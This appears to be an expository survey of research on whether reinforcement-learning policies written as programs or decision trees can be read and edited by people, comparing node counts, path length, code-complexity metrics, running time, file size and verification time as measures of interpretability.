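# Measuring whether policy programs are readable and editable by people

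## Programmatic policies and what it means for a person to read one

A programmatic policy is a rule for choosing actions, written as a computer program. Such policies are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a game character, a robot, a simulated car) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, the numbers that describe its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy maps states to actions. Training looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

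Many of the best-known policies are neural networks, long chains of weighted sums whose weights mean little to anyone who looks at them. Some researchers use programs or decision trees instead, partly because these are easier to check mathematically and some carry over better to unfamiliar settings. The reason they give most often is that such policies are interpretable, meaning that a person could read them and perhaps correct them. For years, hardly anyone tested this claim on people.

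### One task, four policies

CartPole is a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it upright. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step with the pole upright earns one point, up to 200 in an older version of the task and 500 in a newer one.

In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained a neural network with two layers of 64 units each for the newer version, and it averaged 493 points. The network has four inputs and two outputs, which gives it about 4,600 adjustable numbers. A person would have to do several thousand multiplications to find one action by hand.

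A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. Vos and Verwer's trees, which they limited to 16 end points or "leaves", averaged a score of 494, and they found that four leaves were enough for a near-perfect score. In their description of the four-leaf tree, the policy pushes left if the pole is leaning and turning left, right if it is leaning and turning right, and towards the lean if it leans one way and turns the other. Together, these rules amount to pushing towards the lean, whichever way the pole is turning. In the tree itself, the direction of turning can matter only through small differences between the thresholds in the two halves. Vos and Verwer call these thresholds almost equal, and their description omits them. A fluent description can therefore lose part of the policy even when the tree has only four leaves.

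In an oblique tree, each test compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes an ordinary tree as the special case in which only one weight in each test differs from zero. A made-up oblique tree for CartPole could use a single test, pushing the cart right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is above zero, and left otherwise. Suppose the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right but is swinging back to the left at 0.5 radians per second. The sum is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the tree pushes the cart left, whereas the rule "push towards the lean" would push it right.

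Researchers disagree about whether the weighted sum is easier to read. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, argue that trees with multi-feature tests are simpler in structure and need fewer parameters, which makes them potentially more interpretable. The cart-pole experiment in *EVOTER* (2022) supports the point about size, where a single linear rule drew a boundary that was hard to approximate with a four-level ordinary tree. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, disagree. They compare the first test of an ordinary CartPole tree, "pole velocity at most −0.800", with the first test of an oblique one, which adds up all four features with weights of −1.14, −0.30, 0.94 and 0.11 plus a constant, and then turns the result into a probability. The made-up rule above would look less forbidding,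 since it has round weights and only two features. Both sides base their arguments on how the models look rather than on how well people read them.

The fourth policy is a short program by Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. In plain notation it runs:

```
if (sum of recent cart positions) - (latest pole velocity) > 0
then push left
else push right
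```

Anyone can work out the program's action in a few seconds. It is much harder to see why the program should keep a pole upright, since the pole's angle does not appear in it. Two versions of the method that produced it averaged 183 and 143 points on the older, 200-point task, which counts as solved at 195. A neural network reached 198.

### How such programs come about

People do not usually write these programs by hand. One way to produce them is to search a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task, whose grammar fixes what it can express. *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, gives a toy grammar whose programs all have the form "if B then C". With two choices for each letter, it contains four programs. Real grammars allow a vast number, so Verma and colleagues narrow theirs with a "sketch",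 a partial template, and guide the search with a trained neural network. The search tries small changes to the current program and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations. The researchers periodically run the program and add the situations it reaches to this set, because an unfinished program steers the car into places where the network never goes.

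The other common route is distillation, in which a simpler policy learns to imitate a trained network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The network plays first, and the researchers record each state with the network's action. They fit a "student", such as a tree, to these pairs. Then the student plays, the researchers record what the network would have done in each state the student reached, and they refit the student on all the data collected so far. Some methods, such as Vos and Verwer's, skip the network and train the tree directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 22 works that obtain a tree or program by imitation and 13 that learn one directly.

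A tree that imitates a network can perform worse than the network. In Marton and colleagues' tests, a network scored a perfect 500 on CartPole, while the five-level tree that imitated it scored 446. On a harder task, landing a spacecraft, the score fell from 241 to −197. If the tree then replaces the network, a person who reads it is at least reading the policy in use. If the network stays in use, it may behave quite differently from the tree that the person reads.

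### Four abilities under one word

"Interpretable" can mean that a person can follow a single decision, understand the whole policy, predict what the agent will do over time, or change the policy and get the intended result. A person may have some of these abilities without the others.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for one output. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which suggests that someone should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The two kinds differ for trees because the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the path from top to leaf. Marton and colleagues print a CartPole tree with 59 nodes, about thirty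 of them leaves. They trained their trees to a depth of seven, so any one decision takes at most seven comparisons, which is easy to follow. Holding the whole tree in mind is harder, and they explain it by pointing to the upper levels and setting aside many of the lower ones as unnecessary for the task.

Lipton left "reasonable" time undefined but argued that human limits allow it to vary by only a few orders of magnitude. So no type of model is inherently interpretable. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

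Lipton explicitly set reinforcement learning aside and wrote mainly about models that make one prediction at a time. A control policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next state. In MountainCar, for example, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gain speed. The main rule in one of Marton and colleagues' trees is to accelerate left when the car is moving left and right when it is moving right. This rule summarizes the policy, but a reader could not predict the rocking from it without also knowing about the valley and the engine, which the tree does not describe. Kohler and colleagues point out that an operator may have to read a policy many times before an episode ends, so the effort of one reading may be the wrong unit of measurement.

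Editing a policy requires more understanding than reading it. Changing a number in a tree is easy, but a change to a test near the top can send states down entirely different paths, as Marton and colleagues observe about training. The person making the edit has to know which states will be rerouted and what the agent will do in them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes editability in its title and acknowledges the need to test the readability of its programs on a more diverse group, including people from outside machine learning.

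Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of behaviour, or the whole policy. Readable policies go in the last group because an explanation of any one action follows from the policy itself. That seems right for a small tree, but a reader can trace any single action through a large tree without ever understanding the whole policy.

### Three levels of evidence

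*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual framework for testing whether people have one of these abilities. It criticizes most earlier evaluation for relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users on the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses with the model's help. For a control policy, it might mean engineers looking for a fault in a controller they are responsible for. The researcher measures whether the task goes better.
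- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses simpler tasks, often with lay people. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation they see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation they also see the output, and must say what would have to change to get a different one.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. A formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree, stands in for human understanding.

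The third level takes the least effort, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the quantity in question. They also separate global understanding (what patterns the model contains in general) from local understanding (why it made a particular decision), and suggest that different tasks call for different ones. For example, a person needs global understanding to check a controller for hidden bias and local understanding to justify a single action.

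Their list omits a task that matters for policies, which is editing the program. In counterfactual simulation, a person works out how to change the input so that a fixed model responds differently. An engineer who edits a program changes the model itself, which can affect its response to every other input. A good score on counterfactual simulation therefore does not show that a person can edit the program successfully.

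### The printed program as evidence

Early work on programmatic policies used none of the three levels. Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and called their policies compact and "human-readable by construction". Their example was a program that controls the accelerator in a car-racing simulator. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. Both branches use the same standard feedback formula, which combines the current error, the error accumulated over recent steps and the latest change in the error.

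That is a gain over a network with three layers of 600 units, at least for a reader who knows control engineering. The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, so when Verma and colleagues tested how the policy coped with broken sensors, they knew which two to block. The people who built the system could therefore learn something useful from the program. The example doesn't show whether anyone else could, how long it would take, or whether the programs they did not print were as clear. Their search also selected for brevity, choosing the program with fewer "if" statements when lap times were within a second of each other.

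Later papers also presented specific programs and claimed they were interpretable. Bashir and colleagues name Trivedi and others (2021) and Aleixo and Lelis (2023) as examples, alongside Verma's paper. Kohler and colleagues point to a 2022 paper on mazes that found small oblique trees to be optimal and concluded that policies can be readable without performing worse, but didn't show that anyone could read the trees. Vos and Verwer are more candid than most. Besides the CartPole tree, they print a 29-node tree for a harder version in which the pole starts hanging down, and they concede that this tree may be too large to interpret completely. They explain what it does when the cart is far to the left or right, but for brevity they skip the middle region, where the pole has to be swung up and balanced.

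*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes an automatic readability score, reports finding no systematic evaluation of how interpretable programmatic policies are. It attributes this to the cost of such evaluations, especially as the participants may need to know how to program.

The example-program argument also has a more serious problem than small samples. Verma and colleagues say that the policy language and the sketch characterize what they consider interpretable, so any program the search returns is readable by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Bashir and colleagues respond that a neural network is also a program, written in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes. Kohler and colleagues rewrite networks as plain Python, as a sequence of arithmetic steps, and some oblique trees and networks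 can represent the same functions. If being a program were enough to make a policy readable, the 4,600-parameter CartPole network would be readable too.

The claim that programmatic policies are readable is more plausible if it covers only languages with named sensors, "if" statements and familiar operations. But Bashir and colleagues doubt that the choice of language is enough to make a policy readable, because two programs in the same language may differ widely in how easy they are to understand.

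## Counting nodes, depth and lines of code

Programs in the same language can differ greatly in how easy they are to read, so researchers need a way to compare them. Most count parts of the policy, such as nodes or lines of code. A computer can do this instantly, and two groups that count the same parts of a policy will get the same number.

For a decision tree, the usual counts are nodes, leaves and maximum depth. Every test and every leaf is a node. The depth of a leaf is the number of tests a state goes through to reach it, and the maximum depth is that of the deepest leaf. If each test has two outcomes, a tree with n tests has n + 1 leaves and 2n + 1 nodes, so it makes little difference which of these numbers a paper reports. Trees with the same number of tests can still differ greatly in depth.

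Researchers count a program's lines, loops and conditionals ("if" statements). They also record the nesting level, the number of loops or conditionals that enclose a statement.

### Size as evidence of interpretability

Kohler and colleagues name three methods whose developers measured interpretability by counting nodes: VIPER (a 2018 distillation method), Marton and colleagues' tree-learning method, and CUSTARD (2021). Vos and Verwer, who limit the number of leaves, and Verma and colleagues, who prefer fewer "if" statements, also treat smaller size as a sign of interpretability.

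In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) assume that smaller trees are more interpretable. They base this on a warning from the 1980s that people cannot comprehend huge trees, a case in which some chess experts struggled to follow a program that explained itself through a complex tree, and a psychology study in which people preferred simpler explanations, all else being equal. The chess case is the closest to a control policy, but its tree was far too complex for its readers, so it does not show how much a modest reduction would help. The psychology study measured preference, and people may prefer an explanation without understanding it any better.

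The paper's own method grows a tree during training and adds a test only when the estimated gain in future reward exceeds a threshold. On a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, it produced trees averaging 20 nodes when tuned for reward and 7 when tuned for size, compared with 194 for an older tree-growing method. Both versions also earned more reward than the older method, although the size-tuned one failed to learn a good policy in one run out of ten. A seven-node tree has three tests and a 194-node tree has about 97, so even without a reader study, the smaller tree is almost certainly easier to read.

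The results for CUSTARD are harder to interpret. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports depth as well as node counts. In one of its tasks, the agent drives along a three-lane road with potholes, and the state is a single number, the agent's position along the road. Three versions of CUSTARD produced trees with average depths of about 1, 5 and 10. The deepest trees earned the most reward, 49.2 out of a possible 50, against 45.4 for the shallowest. Depth therefore ranks the best policy as the least interpretable, even though a person could write out the deepest tree as a table, since any tree that tests only position divides the road into stretches and assigns a lane to each.

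### Two trees with fifteen tests

Kohler and colleagues object to node counts because a person does not have to read a whole tree to find one action. The expected path length takes account of this. It is the average number of tests between a state and its action:

L = Σ p(leaf) × d(leaf)

The sum is over all leaves, where d is the depth of a leaf and p is the probability that a state the agent encounters reaches that leaf.

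Suppose that two trees have 15 tests each, and therefore 16 leaves. One is balanced, so that every state passes exactly four tests and L is 4. The other is a chain. Its first test sends half of all states straight to a leaf and the rest to the second test, which again sends half of them to a leaf, and so on down to the fifteenth. Its expected path length is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … + 15 × 1/2¹⁵ + 15 × 1/2¹⁵ ≈ 2

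The final term appears twice because the last test leads to two leaves.

| | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 31 | 31 |
| Maximum depth | 4 | 15 |
| Expected path length | 4 | 2.0 |
| Expected path length if all leaves are equally likely | 4 | 8.4 |

The two trees are equally simple when measured by node count. The chain is almost four times as complex as the other tree when measured by maximum depth, but half as complex when measured by expected path length.

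The most useful count depends on what the reader is trying to do. Someone following an ordinary decision will usually finish sooner with the chain. Someone who wants to know the whole policy has to read 15 tests in either tree. An engineer investigating an accident may be interested in the rare states at the bottom of the chain, each of which takes 15 tests. Only one state in 16,384 is that deep, but a controller that acts 50 times a second would encounter one about every five and a half minutes.

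Expected path length also depends on which states the agent visits. If the agent reached all 16 leaves of the chain equally often, L would rise from 2 to 8.4. Moving the agent to a new environment can therefore change L even if the policy stays the same. A small edit to the policy can also change L if it leads the agent into different states.

Some training methods already come close to using expected path length. In CUSTARD, the agent receives a small penalty for every test it applies before acting, so the total penalty for a long path depends on how often the agent uses it. Roth and colleagues record how often the agent visits each node and use these records to decide where to add a test. They could have calculated expected path length from the same records. Both groups instead report the size or depth of the finished tree.

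### What the counts leave out

A test on "pole angle" and a test on "input 3" each count as one node, though a reader without a key to the inputs can understand only the first. Roth and colleagues say that a tree needs labelled attributes as well as a reasonable size. Topin and colleagues likewise say that people can understand the parts of a tree only if its inputs are interpretable.

The number of variables in a test does not affect the node count either. Marton and colleagues' ordinary and oblique CartPole tests each count as one node. In Kohler and colleagues' setup of the Atari game Seaquest, the state has 180 numbers, so a single oblique test could have 180 weights. A tree with only that test would still have three nodes.

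Constants can also make a test harder to read. A reader can easily remember "brake above 0.4", but may wonder whether the extra digits in "brake above 0.4137" matter. The same question arises with the almost equal thresholds in Vos and Verwer's four-leaf tree.

A count can make a policy look more complicated than it is. For example, a program can express the rule "brake if an obstacle is near and the car is fast, or if the light is red and the stop line is close" in one "if" statement with four comparisons. An ordinary tree has to test the light and the stop line in two places, once for when no obstacle is near and once for when an obstacle is near but the car is slow, so it has six tests and 13 nodes. A reader who notices the repetition only has to understand those tests once, but still has to check that the two copies are identical.

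Synthesized programs can also contain code that does nothing. Bashir and colleagues print several programs for Karel the Robot, a teaching environment in which a robot moves around a grid and puts down or picks up markers. In one, the instruction "if the left is clear" encloses a loop that begins "while the left is clear". The "if" is redundant, since the loop would not run anyway when the left is blocked, but it adds a conditional and a level of nesting. A programmer would probably spot this. A loop that Bashir and colleagues deliberately inserted into another program would be harder to spot. It runs only when the robot is standing on a marker, but in that task the episode ends as soon as the robot reaches a marker, so the loop never has any effect. A reader has to know the rules of the task to see this. Pruning can remove some useless code and lower the count.

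The effect of one loop may depend on another. MicroRTS is a small strategy game in which a program gives orders to workers and fighting units. In the language that Bashir and colleagues use for it, a unit that has received an order keeps it for that turn. One of their examples, in plain notation, is:

```
for each unit:
    order it to build a barracks
    for each unit:
        order it to attack the closest enemy
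```

The outer loop first tries to order one worker to build. The inner loop then gives an attack order to every unit that is still free. By the time the outer loop reaches the second worker, that worker already has an order and cannot build. If the loops ran one after the other, every worker would have a chance to build before any of them attacked. Both versions have the same number of lines and loops. Their nesting depth differs, but a reader can't tell from it which orders take priority.

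Bashir and colleagues compared counts of lines, loops and conditionals with people's ratings of game programs, and concluded that none of the counts was a reliable guide. Longer game programs tended to get lower ratings, but the relationship reversed in a small set of C programs that included winners of a contest for unreadable code. One contest winner sorts the letters of a word in 4 lines, while a plain version takes 16. Bashir and colleagues did not collect ratings for the C programs. They assigned the lowest score to the contest winners and the highest to the plain versions, which seems fair for code written to be unreadable.

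### Testing code measures on programmers

Software engineers have used similar counts for decades and have tested them on people more thoroughly. Cyclomatic complexity, one of the best known, estimates the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Other formulas predict readability from surface features such as line length and the number of names. But code can be readable without being easy to understand. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four tidy lines that fetch a web cookie. The names are clear, but a programmer who does not know the library cannot tell whether the call might fail or return nothing.

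The study tested 121 measures, of which 105 describe the code itself and the rest describe its documentation or the programmer's experience. It used 50 methods (named blocks of code that do one job) from ten real Java systems, chosen to differ as much as possible on these measures. The 63 participants were mostly students, but 13 were professional developers. Each received up to eight methods and could look things up online. For each method, they clicked a button to say whether they had understood it. If they said yes, the code disappeared and they answered three questions, about the meaning of a name, the purpose of a call to another part of the system and the use of an outside library. This produced 444 evaluations.

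Many of the measures nearly duplicated each other, so the researchers reduced them to 73. Of these, 51 had no correlation with any indicator of understanding, meaning that the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) was always smaller than 0.1 in size. The strongest correlation was about 0.16. Only one measure was related to the time people took, and only weakly. Statistical models that combined several measures did better, with a correlation of up to 0.37 for correct answers, but their predictions of reading time were still wrong by about two minutes on average, when the average time was under two and a half minutes.

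Differences between readers explain part of this failure. Correct answers varied slightly more between people who read the same method than between methods that the same person read. When Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers, one found a method with nested conditions easy to follow because each condition was simple, but another disliked its nesting.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) tabulates 440 evaluations from this experiment. Participants said they had understood the code in 304 of them, but answered all three questions correctly in only 77. A measure could therefore predict people's ratings perfectly and still be a poor guide to what they had understood.

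In 2017 the software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity, a measure designed to reflect how hard code is to understand. It adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or an "if", and an extra point for each level of nesting around it. If the two fifteen-test trees are written as nested "if" statements and only the points for the tests are counted, the balanced tree scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 49 and the chain scores 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120. Cyclomatic complexity is the same for both, since each has 15 two-way decisions. Rewriting the chain as a flat list of "else if" lines would lower its cognitive complexity by removing the nesting, without changing any action.

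Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, tested the measure on data from ten earlier studies, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. They found these average correlations:

| Indicator of understanding | Studies | Correlation with cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 |
| Rating (higher means easier) | 4 | −0.29 |
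| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 0.00 |

People took longer over code with a high score and rated it as harder, but they were almost as likely to answer correctly. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers make up for difficult code by spending more time on it. The correlation between score and time varied widely across studies, from −0.03 to 0.94.

These correlations look much stronger than those Scalabrino and colleagues found, but part of the gap comes from the method. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results for each piece of code over all its readers, which removes the differences between people. They also converted rank correlations to another scale, on which 0.16 becomes about 0.25. Their result supports using cognitive complexity as a rough guide to how long an average reader will take, but it is much weaker evidence that the metric predicts whether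 a particular reader will understand the code.

In an exam study by Kasto and others, first-year programming students traced some pieces of code by hand to find the output and explained others in plain English. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were related to how well the students traced code, but not to how well they explained it. Tracing corresponds to following one decision of a policy, and explaining is closer to understanding the policy as a whole. The programs were very short, but the result suggests that structural counts may be better for measuring how easily people can follow a single decision than how well they can understand the whole policy.

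Later work has not produced a dependable count. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* reused the code from an earlier experiment, with bachelor's students in place of master's students, and did not reproduce the link that experiment had found between code measures and understanding. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) argues that difficulty is often concentrated in particular places, which a total for the whole program cannot show. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025), the points where code was hardest for a language model to predict tended to match those where programmers' brain activity showed confusion.

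Comparing two pieces of code may be easier than scoring one alone. De Silva and colleagues trained models to predict human judgments of 150 pieces of Java. The models often did no better at predicting a score for one piece than guessing or always giving the most common answer. But they beat these simple strategies in 96.8% of the set-ups when predicting which of two pieces people would find easier on average, or whether the two were about equal. Predictions for individual developers were less consistent. Most of the human data were students' readability ratings, so the models mainly succeeded at predicting which code looks easier. Still, a comparison is enough for a researcher choosing between two policies that perform equally well.

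None of these experiments used control policies, and there are reasons to expect different results. Two of Scalabrino and colleagues' three questions were about other parts of the system or outside libraries, which matter much less in a small policy language, so tests and nesting may account for more of the difficulty there. On the other hand, as Bashir and colleagues point out, people write ordinary code for others to understand, whereas a search algorithm generates a policy to earn reward.

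Scalabrino and colleagues also considered only Java methods of 30 to 70 lines, so their experiment could not show much about the effect of large differences in size. It gives little reason to doubt that Roth and colleagues' seven-node trees are easier to read than trees with 194 nodes, since both use the same features and the same kind of test. A difference between 20 and 25 nodes is much weaker evidence of a difference in readability, because unclear feature names or one awkward constant could easily outweigh it.

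## Running time and file size as stand-ins for reading effort

Counting the tests in a decision tree and the units in a neural network cannot show whether the tree is simpler than the network, because tests and units are different things. Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that would apply to both, so they run each policy and record how many seconds it takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies.

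The two measures correspond to the two kinds of simulatability that Lipton distinguished. Running time, in seconds, stands in for the work of making a single decision, and file size, in bytes, for the size of the whole policy.

### From a trained network to plain Python

Kohler and colleagues start with neural networks that already perform their tasks well and distill them into linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks. These make up 15 classes of policy when different size limits are counted separately, and the experiment produced about 40,000 policies.

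For the distillation they use DAgger, the usual imitation loop, and Q-DAgger, a variant from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), the paper that introduced VIPER. DAgger weights all disagreements with the expert equally. Q-DAgger gives more weight to states where the wrong action would lose a lot of future reward, so that the student's limited size is used for the decisions that matter. In the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score with DAgger, but only 769 with VIPER. A comparison between trees and networks is therefore partly a comparison between the methods that trained them.

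The running times then have to be made comparable. Researchers normally run policies through software libraries, which can calculate a whole layer of a network in one call to highly optimized code. Each call has a fixed overhead, and the code handles many numbers at once, so a larger network may take hardly any longer than a small one. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies in this form, those of very different sizes got similar scores.

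Their solution is unfolding, which means rewriting each policy as plain Python that carries out every operation separately and in order. One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar. The state has two numbers, the car's position and its velocity, and the car can push left, push right or do nothing. The policy calculates a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. A library would do this with one matrix multiplication. The unfolded version has the following form, with letters in place of the constants:

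```
left  = a1 × position + b1 × velocity + c1
none  = a2 × position + b2 × velocity + c2
right = a3 × position + b3 × velocity + c3

best = left
if none > best then best = none
if right > best then best = right
take the action whose score is best
```

In the real policy, each letter is a fixed number, and one of the multipliers is 22.592. Each decision takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons. Unfolding a tree produces nested "if" statements, while unfolding a network produces a weighted sum for every unit, usually followed by a simple operation such as replacing a negative result with zero.

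### Fast trees and small networks

Once they had unfolded the policies, Kohler and colleagues found that trees were faster than networks, but that networks could take up fewer bytes.

Suppose, for example, that a task has four inputs and two actions. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests, but each decision uses only six of them. A network with two hidden layers of four units uses all 40 of its multiplications for every decision, so the tree will run faster. But the network has only ten weighted sums, which take much less space to write out than the tree's 63 tests and 64 actions.

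The choice of measure can therefore determine which policy counts as more interpretable. Someone who has to check a single action would probably prefer the tree in this example. The network is less clearly suited to someone who wants to understand the whole policy. Its ten weighted sums are quick to read, but each layer depends on the one before it. The reader would also have to work out what the intermediate results mean, and the byte count doesn't measure that effort.

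The results also depended on the task. Kohler and colleagues looked for policies that combined high reward with low estimated reading effort, and the best compromise was a network in LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task, but a tree in Pong. The LunarLander result is consistent with Marton and colleagues' finding that their distilled five-level tree failed badly at the same task. Researchers therefore cannot assume in advance that a tree will be the best compromise.

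None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has a 180-number state, so the Seaquest scores compare policies that nobody would want to use. A different training method or a better choice of inputs might still produce a short program that plays Seaquest well.

### Time to verify a policy

Kohler and colleagues consider a third measure, the time a computer needs to prove something about a policy. In a typical verification query, the computer checks whether any state in a given range could make the policy choose a given action. The answer covers every state in the range, including those no test run has reached.

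The theoretical case for this measure comes from Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. They study models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output, and their main results are:

| Question | Tree | Single weighted sum | Neural network |
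|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give a "yes"? | Easy | Very hard (#P-complete) | Very hard (#P-complete) |

"Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, the time needed by every known method grows much faster in the worst case.

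Networks are never easier than trees or weighted sums, which agrees with what most researchers already believed. Whether trees or weighted sums are easier depends on the question. To find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a weighted sum's decision, a computer can rank the inputs by how much they contribute and take the largest until the rest can't change the result, but trees have no such shortcut. Counting is easy for a tree because the computer can add up totals from the leaves upwards. For a weighted sum, counting is as hard as counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit.

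Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability. Their results describe the worst case as models grow, so they are little help in comparing two particular small policies. Their result on depth is similarly coarse, since it separates networks of 6 layers from networks of 36, and only under an unproved assumption. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this work to models that combine several smaller ones, and is also mainly theoretical.

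Kohler and colleagues measured verification times on 500 random queries per environment. They report times only for the queries where the answer was that no such state exists. This makes sense because a solver can stop as soon as it finds one such state, which may happen early by luck, but must rule out every possibility before answering no.

Their test includes only networks, so it avoids a problem they criticize in earlier work, the use of one solver for trees and another for networks. Bastani and colleagues made such a comparison in Pong. They chose five random states and calculated how far each could change before the policy chose a different action. For the 769-node tree, they solved a set of small optimization problems, which took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a network, they used a specialized program called Reluplex, which took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states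 and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

These times depend on the solvers as well as the policies, so a faster solver for networks would narrow the gap without making any network easier to read. The calculation for the tree was also accurate to 0.00001, while the one for the network was accurate only to 0.1, a difference that favoured the network.

Comparing times from a single solver is fairer, but may add little information beyond a node count. Bastani and colleagues used the same method to check both the smaller tree and the 7,967-node tree. The larger tree has about ten times as many nodes and took about thirteen times as long, at 36 to 40 seconds per state.

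Bastani and colleagues presented their trees as verifiable rather than readable. Verification is valuable in its own right, and a computer can prove a fact about a 769-node tree in three seconds even if no person understands the tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes VIPER's deep trees as explainable but not interpretable in the simulatability sense, because people cannot do the computations themselves.

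### Multiplying by 22.592

Running time is a good stand-in for reading effort only if the operations that are slow for a processor are also slow for a person. Suppose the MountainCar policy multiplies a velocity of 0.037 by 22.592. Most people would need a calculator or a pencil to find the answer, but they could see at a glance whether the velocity is above zero. A processor does either operation in a tiny fraction of a second, and it multiplies by 22.592 as quickly as by 2. In plain Python, the difference between multiplying and comparing matters even less, because much of the running time goes to interpreting each instruction.

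Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, estimated how long such operations take people. They taught seven adults six rules for choosing between job candidates, such as multiplying each rating by its importance and adding up the results. Participants had to open the numbers on a screen one at a time with a mouse, which let the researchers check that they were following the rule. From the total time for each choice, the researchers estimated 2.23 seconds for a multiplication, 1.19 for reading a number, 0.84 for an addition and 0.09 for a comparison.

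These estimates give a rough idea of how long a person would need for one MountainCar decision. The linear policy has nine constants, and the state adds two more numbers. Reading all eleven once would take about 13 seconds, and the arithmetic and comparisons nearly 19 more, for a total of about 32. The rule "push right if the velocity is above zero, otherwise left" requires reading two numbers and comparing them, which would take about 2.5 seconds. The linear policy would therefore take a person about 13 times as long. It has 14 arithmetic operations and comparisons where the simple rule has one, so counting operations would give about the same ratio.

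This agreement depends on the numbers being simple. Bettman and colleagues used ratings from 2 to 7 and small whole-number weights, and multiplying 22.592 by 0.037 mentally would take much longer than 2.23 seconds. A calculator would reduce the difference, but the reader would still have to type every digit. The estimate for comparisons is also unreliable because it was not statistically different from zero. Rules with many comparisons also had many steps in which participants ruled out a candidate or a criterion, so the analysis could not separate the two well.

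A model that treated all operations as equal explained 75% of the variation in response time, and giving each operation its own weight raised this to 84%. For the effort that participants reported, the figures were 55% and 59%. Treating operations alike is therefore a reasonable first approximation for response time, but a weaker guide to how hard the work feels.

Some operations are much harder for people than basic arithmetic. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online survey. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what a formula's output would be and how it would behave as one variable changed. The researchers combined the share of correct answers with people's confidence, and fitted this equation to the result:

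score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

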